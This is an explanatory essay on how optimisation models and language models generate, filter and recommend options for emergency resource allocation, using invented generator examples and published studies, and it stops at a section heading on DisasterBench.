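# Who filters and decides among machine-generated options in emergency resource allocation

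## What does it mean to propose, filter and decide in an emergency?

Emergency resource allocation means dividing something scarce, such as ventilators, fire crews, generators or aid money, among people who need more of it than there is, while it can still help them. Emergency managers (the officials who coordinate a jurisdiction's preparations and response), hospital staff and aid agencies have long done this with written plans, telephone calls and judgment. Some computer programs can now list thousands of ways to distribute a stock in seconds, and others can draft a distribution plan in ordinary prose. Somebody still has to say which plans are acceptable, and somebody with the right to choose has to pick one and answer for it to the people who go without.

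### One shortage in five steps

A small invented example shows how the work of proposing, filtering and deciding is divided. A storm has cut off a county's electricity, and the utility expects repairs to take four days. The county owns four portable generators, and nine sites have each asked for one.

The first step is to set an objective, the quantity that a model must maximize or minimize. Here the county's emergency manager chooses to maximize the number of people with power by nightfall. A program can calculate what would follow from this objective or a different one, but choosing between them is a judgment about what matters, so it falls to a person or a public body. Even this first choice is open to dispute, because counting people gives an evening of light in a school gymnasium the same weight as a session of dialysis.

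The next step is to generate options. An option is one complete proposal for who gets how much of the scarce resource, which in this county means a list of four sites. Nine sites allow 126 such lists. An option is feasible if the county can carry it out with the stock, time, staff and rules written into the model. One of the nine sites lies beyond a washed-out bridge, and removing it leaves 70 feasible options. Machines list options like these very well, but people have to supply the facts. If nobody had reported the bridge, the 56 options that include that site would have looked as workable as the rest.

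The objective then ranks the 70 plans. The top plan sends the generators to a school shelter with 400 people, a tower block with 310, a church hall with 260 and a water pump that serves 230, for a total of 1,200 people. Swapping the pump for a community centre with 180 people gives 1,150. That plan is near-optimal, meaning its score is within a stated margin, here 5 percent, of the best possible value. Both plans leave out a nursing home with 120 residents and a dialysis clinic with 90 patients.

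The filtering step should determine whether that is tolerable. A filter is a rule or procedure that removes or ranks options before anyone chooses. It should reflect public values, meaning what a community wants its authorities to respect, such as saving lives, equal treatment and care for the worst off. Suppose the county board voted a year ago to put sites with powered medical equipment first, and the clinic and the nursing home are the only two such sites. The rule cuts 70 options to 15, and the best of the 15 serves 920 people, 280 fewer than the best of the original 70. A machine can apply the rule instantly and report this difference, but it has no standing to write the rule or decide whether the difference is acceptable.

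Filters can also be introduced without a vote. Suppose the software shows a busy official only its five highest-scoring plans, for convenience. That limit is also a filter, and in this county all five plans leave the dialysis clinic without power. The official could choose freely among them but could not avoid the outcome she might most have wanted to prevent.

Choosing an option makes it binding. Decision authority is the recognised right to make that choice, with the duty to answer for it. A program may set the 15 plans side by side or recommend one, but its recommendation is not binding until someone with decision authority adopts it. Disaster agencies, hospitals and aid organisations differ on which institution should hold that authority.

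A decision is legitimate when it is made by people entitled to make it, in a way that those affected have reason to accept. A decision can meet one of these conditions without the other. An emergency manager who sends a generator to her brother's hotel instead of a nursing home is entitled to allocate generators, but the nursing home has no reason to accept what she did. A retired engineer might draw up a plan that everyone would accept and still have no right to take the county's trucks to carry it out.

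The last step is to carry out the plan and review it. Software can route the trucks, track the generators and compare the number of people served with the number predicted. Crews and supervisors deal with problems such as a generator that will not start, and they need to know how far they may depart from the plan without asking. Afterwards, the county has to hear from the village that lost its water and decide whether the medical rule should stand. To do that honestly, it needs a record of the options it rejected and why.

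### What an emergency changes

Public authorities routinely ration school places, social housing and organ transplants, and most of the five steps look the same there as in an emergency. But in an emergency, time is short, information is poor, harm is often irreversible and the usual procedures are suspended. Each of these differences affects the value of a machine's list of options.

In *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, written for the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital programme, Greenberg and Anderson (2026) asked officials from 14 American states, counties, cities and towns what took up most of their resources. Officials from jurisdictions of all sizes most often named situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening and where. One county official described still assembling this information by hand. Others feared misjudging a key signal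 amid the noise and acting wrongly or too late. If an optimisation program works from hand-copied figures, any copying errors carry over into its ranked options, and the ranking does not reveal them.

Local emergency managers are short of time partly because they are short of staff. A 2025 survey by Argonne National Laboratory, cited by Greenberg and Anderson, found that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. Proposals for machine-assisted allocation tend to rely on a reviewer who has time to examine the options, but in many counties that person also has other duties, such as answering the telephone.

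Reviewing a decision afterward can't undo some of the harm it causes. A family assigned the wrong school can appeal and move the child later, but a patient who misses dialysis for four days may die before anyone hears the complaint. Review therefore mostly protects people in the next emergency, and safeguards for people in the current one have to apply earlier, when options are proposed, filtered and decided on.

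In ordinary times, authorities make many allocation decisions slowly and publicly, through tenders, budgets, hearings and waiting lists. In a crisis they shorten or drop these routines, and whatever remains has more influence on the outcome. One official told Greenberg and Anderson that their jurisdiction has no shared emergency fund, so each department pays for whatever it deploys, and departments end up negotiating over resources in the middle of an incident. Ability to pay then acts as a filter, though nobody chose it for that purpose. Written plans can partly remedy this if people can use them, but another participant said that leafing through a 120-page plan during an incident is "not ideal".

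### Three kinds of program

People use "AI" to mean several kinds of software, which are used at different stages of an allocation decision. An optimisation model searches for the allocation that scores best on a given objective within given limits. A predictive score estimates something about each person or place, such as the chance that a building has collapsed or that a patient will survive, and a separate step is needed to turn the estimates into an allocation. A language model generates text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It can draft a whole plan or an argument for one, but the quantities may not add up and the trucks it lists may not exist.

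The value judgments are easiest to find in an optimisation model, because somebody had to write down the objective. They are harder to see in a score. A county that serves sites in order of predicted damage has adopted a priority rule, even though the ranking looks like a report of fact. With a language model, there may be no stated objective to inspect.

### What agencies use in 2026

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, is the widest survey of the American market. The team divided the field into 45 task areas and searched for products between October 2025 and March 2026, using conference exhibitor lists, company databases, web searches, language models and expert tips. They found 1,892 candidates and kept 1,179, from 717 companies. Language models gathered the product details from public sources, a second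 model from a different provider checked them, and seven analysts reviewed a random sample of 240 products, agreeing with one another 93 percent of the time. The analysts judged whether each entry was plausible on the published evidence, so their review does not show whether a product does what its maker claims.

About 53 percent of the products serve response, 36 percent recovery and 12 percent preparedness (figures are rounded). The response products are spread very unevenly across task areas. The table shows a selection of task areas, and many products appear in more than one.

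| Response task area | Products | What the AI mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness and hazard monitoring | 516 | Collects data and tracks changes |
| Incident coordination and decision support | 340 | Summarises information, models scenarios |
| Initial damage assessment | 209 | Classifies damage from images |
| Public information and alerts | 131 | Drafts, translates and targets messages |
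| Resource request, allocation and logistics | 118 | Tracks resources, works out where to send them |
| Intake and dispatch of requests for help | 96 | Transcribes, translates and summarises calls |
| Shelter and mass care | 25 | Answers questions, matches donations |

About one product in ten, then, has something to do with allocation as in the generator case. The 118 products in this category include tools that work out where a truck should go, but also tools that only show where it is, dashboard cameras and delivery drones. Most are commercial fleet and supply-chain products that their makers or users have adapted for disasters. Other categories also contain some tools that make recommendations, such as programs that turn flood forecasts into suggested protective actions. The number of tools that recommend allocations, rather than only provide information, is therefore unknown.

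Most of the tools that Jensen and colleagues reviewed supply risk scores, hazard maps, detections, forecasts, transcripts or drafts, which somebody else must put together before anyone can make a decision. The RAND team thinks people should continue to do that work. But it also notes that some of the platforms that run emergency operations centres now include assistants that summarise incoming data, write situation reports and answer questions in plain language. The team describes this as a move from providing data to "synthesized judgment support". When an official reads only the summary, a program has filtered the facts, even if no program has ranked the plans.

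Emergency agencies do not necessarily use the products that are on the market. RAND classed a quarter of the products as purpose-built for emergency management and found evidence that agencies had used another 24 percent there. For 48 percent, it found only that they might be useful. RAND did not observe use in particular jurisdictions or measure performance. For adoption, it relied on 2025 surveys, in which artificial intelligence was the least accessible of eight technologies for both state and local offices. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. Only 3 percent of state offices passed AI resources on to local or tribal offices. These figures are more than a year old and the market changes quickly, so access has probably grown since.

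Practical obstacles may matter as much as reluctance. Sixty-two percent of the products need technical work to connect to an agency's existing systems, and most stop working without an internet connection, which often fails in the storms that create the shortage. Sixty-eight percent of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help.

Greenberg and Anderson studied the same field through its practitioners. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Aspen Digital held workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organisations, and it published the results on 4 August 2026. Aspen Digital convened the participants and the study describes no random sampling, so its counts show what an engaged group thinks and should not be taken to represent the profession. Participants most often reported using language models, for research,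 note-taking, translation, summaries and drafts of incident plans. Some did so through personal accounts, without their employer's approval. One state official had cut the time needed to prepare a federal disaster declaration request from several days to hours.

The study describes allocation almost entirely in terms of what people hope for or are still building. Participants named 40 promising uses, including matching needs with resources and predicting impacts to decide where to send help. One nonprofit executive wanted forecasts that would direct resources to hotspots early in an emergency, and another said his organisation was building a system to track volunteers as they deploy and return. One city was building dispatch software that would automate notifications once a human had approved them. The study's guiding principles also require public officials to stay accountable for decisions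 based on a machine's output, but this requirement leaves open how a hurried official should check that output.

Both studies are part of an initiative by the Markle Foundation, which paid for the RAND work and wants emergency management to use more AI. RAND states that it worked independently. Both studies report limited adoption and tools that do only part of the job. A sponsor promoting AI would be unlikely to want those findings, so I see little reason to think the sponsorship exaggerated the obstacles.

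*As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026), a Newsweek article of 29 October, describes a platform planned by the company Ready2Go. It would let residents register medical and mobility needs before a disaster and would use AI to help match requests for assistance with available resources. That comes close to the generator problem, but the platform is still in development and the description is the company's own. In the same article, Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the International Association of Emergency Managers' US council, warned that vendors' demonstrations often rely on "controlled scenarios and clean data".

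Agencies that do spend money often spend it on systems they already have. The Federal Emergency Management Agency estimated that rebuilding parts of its crisis management system would cost $16 million to $25 million and take two to three years, Daftari reports, so it moved the system to a cloud service run by the software company Juvare instead. Juvare also sells one of the AI assistants in RAND's catalogue, though the move is not evidence that the agency uses it. The move does suggest that machine-made summaries and proposals may reach an operations centre as a new feature in software the staff already use, without a separate decision to involve a machine in allocation.

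## How do optimisation models produce several workable plans?

The county with four generators had only 70 feasible options, so a program could score every one. Most real allocation problems have far too many options for that, so analysts write them as optimisation models and pass them to a solver, a program that finds the best option without listing all the others. By default, a solver returns a single plan. Around 1980, American engineers worked out the extra steps needed to get several good plans from the same model, for sewage systems and land use.

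### What goes into the model

In a second invented example, a region has 12 generators to divide among three districts. Each generator helps 100 people in district A, 80 in B or 50 in C. District A can use at most 8 generators, B at most 6 and C at most 4.

The decision variables are the quantities that somebody can choose, here the numbers of generators *a*, *b* and *c* sent to the three districts. An option is one set of values for all of them, written (*a*, *b*, *c*). The objective is the number of people helped:

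100*a* + 80*b* + 50*c*

The constraints are the limits that every option must respect:

*a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 12, *a* ≤ 8, *b* ≤ 6, *c* ≤ 4, all whole numbers of zero or more

These constraints allow 260 options, 25 of which use every generator. The best option, (8, 4, 0), helps 1,120 people. A generator helps the most people in A, so A gets all it can use. The remaining four go to B, because moving one of them to C would help 30 fewer people.

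Nobody can see the answer this way when there are thousands of variables, and a solver can't test every option either. Many solvers use a technique called branch and bound, which splits the options into groups and discards a group once calculations prove that no option in it can beat the best plan found so far. If the search runs to the end, the plan it returns is provably the best one for the model as written. The proof covers only the numbers and limits that somebody entered. It doesn't show whether C's residents should go without, because no term in the objective counts that as a loss.

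### Pareto fronts and the aims nobody wrote down

One remedy is to add a second aim. Suppose the regional coordinator wants to help as many people as possible and also to send generators to C. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible plan does better on one aim without doing worse on another, and the set of all such plans is the Pareto front. Here the front has five plans: (8, 4, 0) helps 1,120 people, (8, 3, 1) helps 1,090, (8, 2, 2) helps 1,060, (8, 1, 3) helps 1,030 and (8, 0, 4) helps 1,000. Each generator that goes to C instead of B lowers the total by 30 people, and the coordinator can decide how many to send to C.

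*Emergency Resource Layout with Multiple Objectives under Complex Disaster Scenarios* (2023) describes a model for siting rescue stations that produced 40 Pareto-optimal schemes. The study lists eight schemes as best on cost, nine on coverage and fairness, and seven on rescue time. Two schemes appear on both the cost and coverage lists, and one appears on both the cost and time lists. None appears on both the coverage and time lists, so an official who cares about fairness and speed has to give up some of one or the other, a trade-off that a single optimal plan would not have shown.

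A Pareto front shows conflicts only between objectives that someone has specified. Dubois and Ernst (2021), in *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*, point out that multi-objective methods generally assume that planners know which objectives matter and can model them. Objectives that planners overlook, through ignorance or unconscious bias, are left out, as are those that nobody can express in numbers.

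The generator example shows how this can go wrong. Residents might turn out to care about the smallest share any district receives of the generators it could use. The plan (7, 3, 2) gives every district at least half, with seven of eight for A, three of six for B and two of four for C. Yet it is not on the front, because (8, 2, 2) sends C the same two generators and helps 20 more people. All five plans on the front leave some district with a third or less of what it could use, so a coordinator who saw only the front would never see the plan that residents preferred.

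Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, made this argument in general form. He wrote that because models of public problems leave out important elements, the best plan may lie in the "inferior region", among the options that a multi-objective analysis rejects. He criticised multi-objective models as much as the older least-cost ones, since analysts had often built both hoping to obtain "the answer". He also thought that people's trade-offs between aims are irregular enough to give a problem many separate local optima. He concluded that optimisation models should generate alternatives, help people evaluate and elaborate them, and prompt human creativity.

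Others had similar doubts. In *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making*, Liebman (1976) had already blamed the poor reception of formal optimisation on the nature of public problems, which have fuzzy constraints and multiple, vague objectives. In *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) complained that planners usually compared only a few alternatives because they lacked staff, time and computing power.

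If the coordinator had added the missing aim by making the smallest share a third objective, (7, 3, 2) would have joined the front. But this helps only once somebody has noticed the omission, and people often notice what they care about when they see a plan that violates it. Adding aims also has drawbacks. Chang and colleagues note that computing the whole front may be impractical when there are many more than two objectives, and that many plans along it hardly differ from one another. Still, Brill's argument establishes only that the best plan may lie off the front. How often it does will vary from problem to problem and depends on how much the model leaves out.

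### Searching for plans that differ

The method that grew out of this argument is called modelling to generate alternatives. It starts from the ordinary optimum, here 1,120 people. The analyst then decides how much of that score to give up in exchange for choice. With a margin of 10 percent, any plan that helps at least 1,008 people counts as near-optimal. For a model that minimises cost, Dubois and Ernst write the same condition as

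*f*(*x*) ≤ (1 + ε) *f*(*x*\*)

where *x*\* is the cheapest plan, *f* is the cost and ε is the margin. In the generator example 15 plans pass, 12 of which use every generator.

The analyst next turns the score into a constraint and gives the solver a new objective that favours plans different from the first. In Brill's hop-skip-jump method, the solver minimises the sum of all the variables that were above zero in the first plan. That plan used A and B, so the solver now minimises *a* + *b* while still helping at least 1,008 people. Filling C with four generators would make the plan most different, but the best such plan, (8, 0, 4), helps only 1,000 people. The solver can therefore give C at most three. Two plans tie, (8, 1, 3) with 1,030 people and (7, 2, 3) with 1,010, and the solver returns whichever it happens to reach.

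For the next plan, the analyst minimises the sum of every variable used so far, and repeats this until the search finds nothing new or there are enough plans. With only three districts, the search soon runs out of new plans. After the second plan, every district has received generators in at least one plan, so minimising the sum only leaves a generator in the depot, as in (8, 3, 0) with 1,040 people. In a problem with hundreds of sites, the method has many more plans to find.

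A plan can be different without being fair. Hop-skip-jump gave C more generators, but in (8, 1, 3) it did so mostly by taking them from B, which gets one of the six it could use. An analyst who wants an even spread has to search for it. Keeping the floor of 1,008 people and maximising the smallest share of usable generators that any district receives gives (7, 3, 2), which helps 1,040 people, and (6, 4, 2), which helps 1,020. In both plans, C gets half of what it could use. B also gets half in the first plan, but two-thirds in the second. Choosing between helping 20 more people and giving B a larger share means scoring the plans by public values, which is a separate task from generating them.

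| Plan (A, B, C) | People helped | Percent of the optimum | Smallest share of usable generators | How the search finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4, 0) | 1,120 | 100 | 0% (C) | Original objective |
| (8, 2, 2) | 1,060 | 95 | 33% (B) | Pareto front |
| (7, 3, 2) | 1,040 | 93 | 50% (B and C) | Maximising the smallest share |
| (8, 1, 3) | 1,030 | 92 | 17% (B) | Hop-skip-jump; also on the Pareto front |
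| (6, 4, 2) | 1,020 | 91 | 50% (C) | Maximising the smallest share |
| (7, 2, 3) | 1,010 | 90 | 33% (B) | Hop-skip-jump |

The choice of margin affects the resulting plans as much as the search does. At 5 percent, the minimum rises to 1,064 people, and no plan that meets it gives C more than one generator. Mathematics alone can't determine whether 5 or 10 percent is the right margin. Chang and colleagues ran hop-skip-jump on a wastewater system with both margins to test how much the differences among the plans depended on the margin.

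Accepting a slightly lower score on the stated aim can sometimes improve a plan greatly in other ways. In *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025) built a small problem with two quantities, only the first of which the solver maximises. At the optimum the first is 100 and the second is 1, but accepting 99 on the first lets the second rise to 100. This optimum depends on a slight change they made to one constraint. Before the change, many plans tied at 100 on the first quantity, with the second anywhere from 1 to 100, and the solver would have picked among them arbitrarily. They designed the problem to show that this can happen, so it is little evidence of how often it does. But errors as small as that change are common in emergency data, and an official who sees only the optimum cannot tell whether a plan with nearly the same score would be much better overall.

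### Later variants

Chang and colleagues also drew a set of variables at random and maximised their sum, again keeping the original score at or above a set minimum. Each run is independent of the others and can produce a plan that no analyst would have thought of. Another of their methods kept the many acceptable plans found during a branch-and-bound search, then screened out near-duplicates. Somebody first has to define how different two plans must be for both to be kept.

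Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, applied the hop-skip-jump method to a regional planning commission's land-use model and found plans that scored well on the modelled aims but laid out the land very differently. *Genetic algorithm approaches for addressing unmodeled objectives in optimization problems* (2000) adapted this search for good but different plans to genetic algorithms, which create new plans by combining and altering old ones.

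Most recent work comes from energy planning, where two power systems of nearly equal cost can be very different. *G-ORACLE* (2026) describes a more systematic search. The solver finds the near-optimal plan that lies furthest in some direction, for instance the one with the most wind power. The plans found so far outline a many-sided shape, and the search uses the shape's faces to choose which directions to try next. The near-optimal set has a finite number of corners, so the search can recover all of it in a finite number of steps. Viens and colleagues note that, for less specialised work, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX can already store a "solution pool" of alternatives, though their makers do not publish how the solvers build it.

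Crozier (2025), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness*, applied the method to running a power grid, where the pace of decisions is closer to that of an emergency. Grid operators often rely on a simplified model of electrical flow, and the best plan in that model can be physically impossible. Crozier searched for near-optimal alternatives on 13 test networks where this happened. On every network, she found at least one that worked under more realistic physics. Having several plans therefore gives some protection when the model is wrong about what is feasible, provided that somebody can test the plans against something more accurate than the model. Brill's argument did not emphasise this benefit.

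Crozier also found that the choice of search rule drastically changed how many solutions turned up and how good they were. Ordinary hop-skip-jump minimises the lines in use, so it tends to produce sparsely connected networks, whereas operators generally prefer spare paths. She therefore tried a version that rewards switching on unused lines. The rule used to make plans differ thus also biases which kinds of plan the search produces. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) argues more generally that the variety in such a list comes from modelling decisions, usually made without the people affected, and does not guarantee that any plan reflects their interests. That gives whoever draws up the list some power over the outcome, even when someone else chooses the plan.

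### Missing aims, wrong numbers and long lists

None of these methods can search for plans that serve an aim missing from the data. If no register records which homes have an oxygen machine, no search rule can favour the districts where those homes are. A varied list may contain a plan that happens to serve those homes well, and a district nurse who reads the list may recognise it. The benefit Brill hoped for comes from people with this kind of local knowledge. If none of them sees the options, a varied list has little advantage over a single plan in meeting unrecorded needs.

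Wrong numbers do more damage because they affect every plan at once. Suppose most large buildings in district A turn out to have backup power, so a generator there helps 40 people instead of 100. The best plan is now (2, 6, 4), which helps 760 people. The original search would have rejected this plan because it scored only 880 on the old figures. The old optimum, (8, 4, 0), now helps 640. Only three of the 12 near-optimal plans that used every generator are still within 10 percent of the best, so a coordinator could have compared all 12 carefully and still chosen badly.

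Errors like this are normal in disasters. *Stochastic Optimization Models for Location and Inventory Prepositioning of Disaster Relief Supplies* (2020), a study of where to store relief goods in advance, says that estimates of damage and demand made before a disaster are "often inaccurate". It compares a model that relies on one assumed pattern of demand with a more cautious model that guards against a range of patterns. The first opens fewer depots and stores less, which saves money beforehand but leads to larger shortages later. The cautious model consistently did better when simulated demand departed from the assumed pattern. *Bi-objective facility location under uncertainty with an application in last-mile disaster relief* (2020) found that building randomness into a model with two aims produced more robust plans. Both remedies change the model, and generating more alternatives from a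 model that treats one estimate as certain does not have the same effect.

The two approaches can be combined. According to *G-ORACLE*, Grochowicz and colleagues found the near-optimal energy systems for each of several past weather years and kept the designs that appeared in every set. In the generator example, a coordinator who doubted the figure for A could run the search with both 100 and 40 and keep the plans that pass both times, which are (6, 6, 0), (6, 5, 1) and (5, 6, 1). All three are reasonable whichever figure is right, but they give C at most one generator, so protecting against this error makes the allocation less fair. The technique also requires somebody to suspect the error beforehand.

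The results can also be hard to interpret. *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these methods typically produce hundreds of complete plans in energy planning, and treats how to present them as an open research question. Analysts often report the range that each quantity takes across the plans. In the generator example, the near-optimal plans give A between 5 and 8 generators, B between 1 and 6, and C between 0 and 3. A reader might conclude that (5, 4, 3) is acceptable, since each number is within its range and the total is 12, but this plan helps only 970 people and fails the test. Lau and colleagues warn against this misreading, because values from separate ranges cannot always be combined in one plan.

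Another way to shorten the list is to report what all the plans share. Dubois and Ernst compute such necessary conditions for the European electricity grid, for example the least new transmission capacity that any plan within a given margin of the lowest cost must include. Here, a necessary condition would be that every near-optimal plan sends at least five generators to A and at least one to B. A coordinator could dispatch those six at once and debate the other six. But a list of common features omits much of what distinguishes the plans, which is what people disagree about.

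Analysts can also show a small sample of very different plans, or put the whole set on a screen where users narrow it down. Lau and colleagues also let users impose new limits and objectives on the set and get answers in seconds. They imagine a local environmental group that wants to spare prime farmland and a climate group that wants fewer new gas plants, each finding a plan it likes and then looking for a compromise. The method is fast because it blends plans the solver has already found. Blending works for divisible quantities, such as money or litres of fuel, but not for generators, because the plan halfway between (8, 4, 0) and (8, 1, 3) would give B two and a half of them. Another difficulty is that, in research Lau and colleagues cite, people's stated preferences differed from those their choices revealed, and could change with new information. This kind of negotiation suits a utility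 that is planning for decades, but it is hard to picture in the many American emergency agencies that have one full-time employee or none.

### Assigning volunteers in a flood

*A priority-driven constructive heuristic for assigning and scheduling spontaneous volunteers* (Sperling, 2026) illustrates what such models can do at the scale and speed of a disaster. Its scenarios draw on the 2013 flood in the German city of Halle, when large numbers of people turned up unasked to help, and someone had to match them to jobs such as filling sandbags and distributing supplies.

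The model has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of volunteer, activity and half-hour slot over the next 24 hours. In the largest cases there are 10,000 volunteers, 87 activities and 48 slots, or almost 42 million combinations before the program rules any out. The constraints cover skills, availability and travel time, and set a minimum stint of two hours and a maximum of eight hours' work. Volunteers who already have an assignment keep it when the plan changes.

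The objectives follow a strict order, based on what relief practitioners said they wanted. The solver first covers the most urgent class of tasks as fully and as early as it can. It then covers the next class without giving up any of that, and finally evens out staffing between tasks. This order settles in advance the trade-offs that a Pareto front would leave open, so no improvement in balance can justify losing even one assignment to an urgent task.

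Sperling simulated 16 scenarios ten times each, with a new plan due every half hour for 20 rounds, for a total of 3,200 planning problems. She gave each problem to the solver Gurobi and to her own heuristic, which builds a good plan without proving that it is the best. The heuristic picks the most urgent class of tasks that still needs people, then the earliest time slot, then the activity with the largest staff shortage. It assigns the suitable volunteer who can start soonest, then repeats the process.

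Gurobi, using 16 processor threads on a university supercomputer, overran the half-hour limit in 61.8 percent of the problems. A substantial part of the time went into building the model before solving began. The heuristic used one thread and took a median of 118 seconds and at most about six and a half minutes. On the two objectives for covering urgent tasks, its median shortfall against Gurobi's best plan was almost always below 1 percent and 3 percent respectively. It did worse at balancing staff between priority levels, where the median shortfall was 21 percent and a quarter of cases exceeded 68 percent. Sperling cautions that these percentages look inflated where the best possible imbalance is close to zero. All the results come from simulations based on one flood, so they show that the method is fast enough for the job but not how well its plans would work with real volunteers.

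Each run also yields only one plan, so an analyst using hop-skip-jump would have to solve the model again for each alternative. In most of these problems, the exact solver could not finish even one run in time. The heuristic could run about 15 times in half an hour, but its rules always favour the same priorities. A coordinator who wanted substantially different plans would have to reorder the priorities between runs.

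## What do language models propose, and where do they go wrong?

The optimisation models described so far need someone who can write variables, constraints and an objective in a form a solver accepts. An emergency office with one employee is unlikely to have such a person. Language models are appealing largely because they take requests and draft answers in ordinary sentences.

Developers use this ability in three ways. They ask the model to write the whole plan, to turn an official's wishes into an objective for a solver, or to suggest several actions that a simulator or other program then tests. A person has to check more when more of the plan rests on the model's text alone.

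### Writing the plan directly

DisasterResponseGPT, which Goecks and Waytowich proposed in 2023, is an early example of prompting a general-purpose language model to produce disaster action plans quickly. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management*, a 2025 survey by Lei, Dong and colleagues, lists no other system under rescue planning. Much of the other response work it reviews sorts social media posts, extracts place names or writes summaries. Some of that work comes close to allocation by matching posts that ask for help with similarly worded posts that offer it.

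Language models can write fluent proposals that contain simple errors. For example, a model asked to divide 12 generators among three districts might assign eight to district A, three to B and two to C, with a sensible reason for each, even though the total is 13. An official can catch that error by adding three numbers, but nobody can check a roster for thousands of flood volunteers by eye.

Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *RESPONSE*, point out that users have trouble verifying the answers of systems like DisasterResponseGPT. They also showed people photographs of floods, fires and other incidents and asked what resource was missing and what to do immediately, after a week and after a month. GPT-4 then answered questions built from their descriptions, within the same 15-word limit. Human raters judged GPT-4's answers better than people's in only 37 percent of cases for immediate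 action, but in 58 percent for the longer horizons. To protect a home near a river from flooding, a person suggested sandbags, while GPT-4 advised avoiding contact and reporting to the authorities.

An answer can lose such a comparison without being wrong, and the people GPT-4 lost to were laypeople. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the test shows how the first planning systems performed but provides very little evidence of what a current model would write.

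### From a sentence to an objective

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps a conventional optimiser and uses a language model for a smaller task. The system is designed around the work of ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Some women stop listening. A live call from a health worker can help, but the women far outnumber the workers, so a program chooses whom to call. The scarcity here is routine, not an emergency, but the allocation problem has the same structure.

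The program classes each woman as engaged if she listens to a message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. Her state can change whether or not anyone calls her, and past records show how likely each change is. The program searches for the calling policy with the highest total reward over time, given a fixed number of calls. This is called a restless multi-armed bandit problem. ARMMAN's standing objective gives a reward of 1 for an engaged woman and 0 otherwise, so every woman counts equally. Somebody normally has to rewrite that reward function by hand to favour a particular group.

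With the Decision-Language Model, the rewriting goes as follows:

1. An official types the aim as a sentence. The method needs no other human input.
2. The language model receives the sentence, a list of what the records hold about each woman, and notes on how to write the code. It writes two candidate reward functions.
3. A separate program works out a calling policy for each candidate and simulates the results.
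4. That program reports what share of the engagement came from each group, for instance each age range, education level and income bracket.
5. The language model picks the candidate whose results best fit the sentence. The chosen candidate then goes into the prompt for another round.

Behari and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini Pro on 16 aims. For each aim they also wrote the reward function that they had in mind, which the model never saw, and used it to score the outcome:

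score = (*R* − *R*\_random) / (*R*\_intended − *R*\_random)

A policy's score is based on the reward it earns under the intended function, with 0 for calling women at random and 1 for optimising that function directly. ARMMAN's equal-weight objective averaged 0.57, the language model's first attempt 0.87, and the full procedure 0.93. The full procedure beat the equal-weight objective on all 16 aims and reached at least 0.9 on 11 of them.

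These are good scores, but they may not show how much the model decided on its own. One aim was to favour the oldest women. In the team's intended function, an engaged woman in the oldest group counts 21 times as much as any other. In the published example of the model's first attempt, she counts about 1.7 times as much, and in the example written after feedback, only 1.2 times. All three functions favour older women. People who ask for a group to be given priority seldom specify how much, so whoever writes the code, in this case the language model, has to choose a number.

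In the generator region, that number can determine whether district B or district C gets four of the generators. Suppose the coordinator asks for "some priority for district C", and a language model responds by multiplying the value of each person helped there by a weight. At a weight of 1.5, a generator is worth 75 in C and 80 in B, so the solver returns (8, 4, 0) as before and C gets nothing. At 1.7, a generator in C is worth 85, and the solver returns (8, 0, 4), which gives C all it can use and B nothing. Both weights are reasonable readings of the request, and both plans would pass a check of the constraints.

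Vague wording also led the model to choose features the team had not intended. The team meant the aim "Technically Challenged" to favour women who depend on a husband's or relative's phone. The model's first attempt favoured women who could not read, used a husband's phone or took calls in the evening. After feedback, it favoured those who used a husband's phone and had a link to certain organisations. Behari and colleagues describe the match between the model's choice of features and their own as consistently high. Yet by their own figures, on six of the 16 aims, more than half of the features it chose, on average, were not in the intended function, even after feedback. Scores often stayed high anyway, which the team suggests is because the substitutes were correlated with the right features. A woman who fits the official's description but not the substitute could still be missed.

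The results by group in step 4 are the most useful part for an official, who can see when most of the benefit is going to the wrong age range without reading any code. Behari and colleagues expect health experts to watch these figures and intervene, but in the experiment the language model judged its own candidates. The team tested the system in a simulation based on records of 7,668 mothers, with prompts in English, and did not deploy it.

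### Suggestions for another program to test

The third use also relies on simulating a proposal before anyone acts on it, as in step 3. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of how language models can help dispatch drones, recommends this. A model may invent a constraint, misread a map description, or ignore a battery or weather limit. The survey therefore treats the model's output as candidates to be checked by route planners, communication models, simulated copies of the system and in-flight monitors. Giving the model reference documents reduces these errors only when the documents are relevant and current and the model uses them faithfully.

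This arrangement is attractive because a language model can suggest things the solver has no variable for. If there are four generators to allocate and a dialysis clinic has lost power, it might propose driving the patients to a hospital that has power. The optimisation models in the previous section could not propose this, because their only variables were where the generators go. Brill argued for something close to this in 1979, when he wrote that computers should prompt human creativity. But a checker built on the same variables as the optimisation models can't test the suggestion. It can confirm that a plan uses no more than 12 generators, but somebody has to telephone the hospital to find out whether it has free dialysis machines.

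*LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* notes that the stronger models run on distant servers, which may be slow or unreachable in an emergency. Models small enough to run on the drone avoid that delay and keep sensitive data on board, but they are worse at handling complex instructions.

### Chaining tools in DisasterBench

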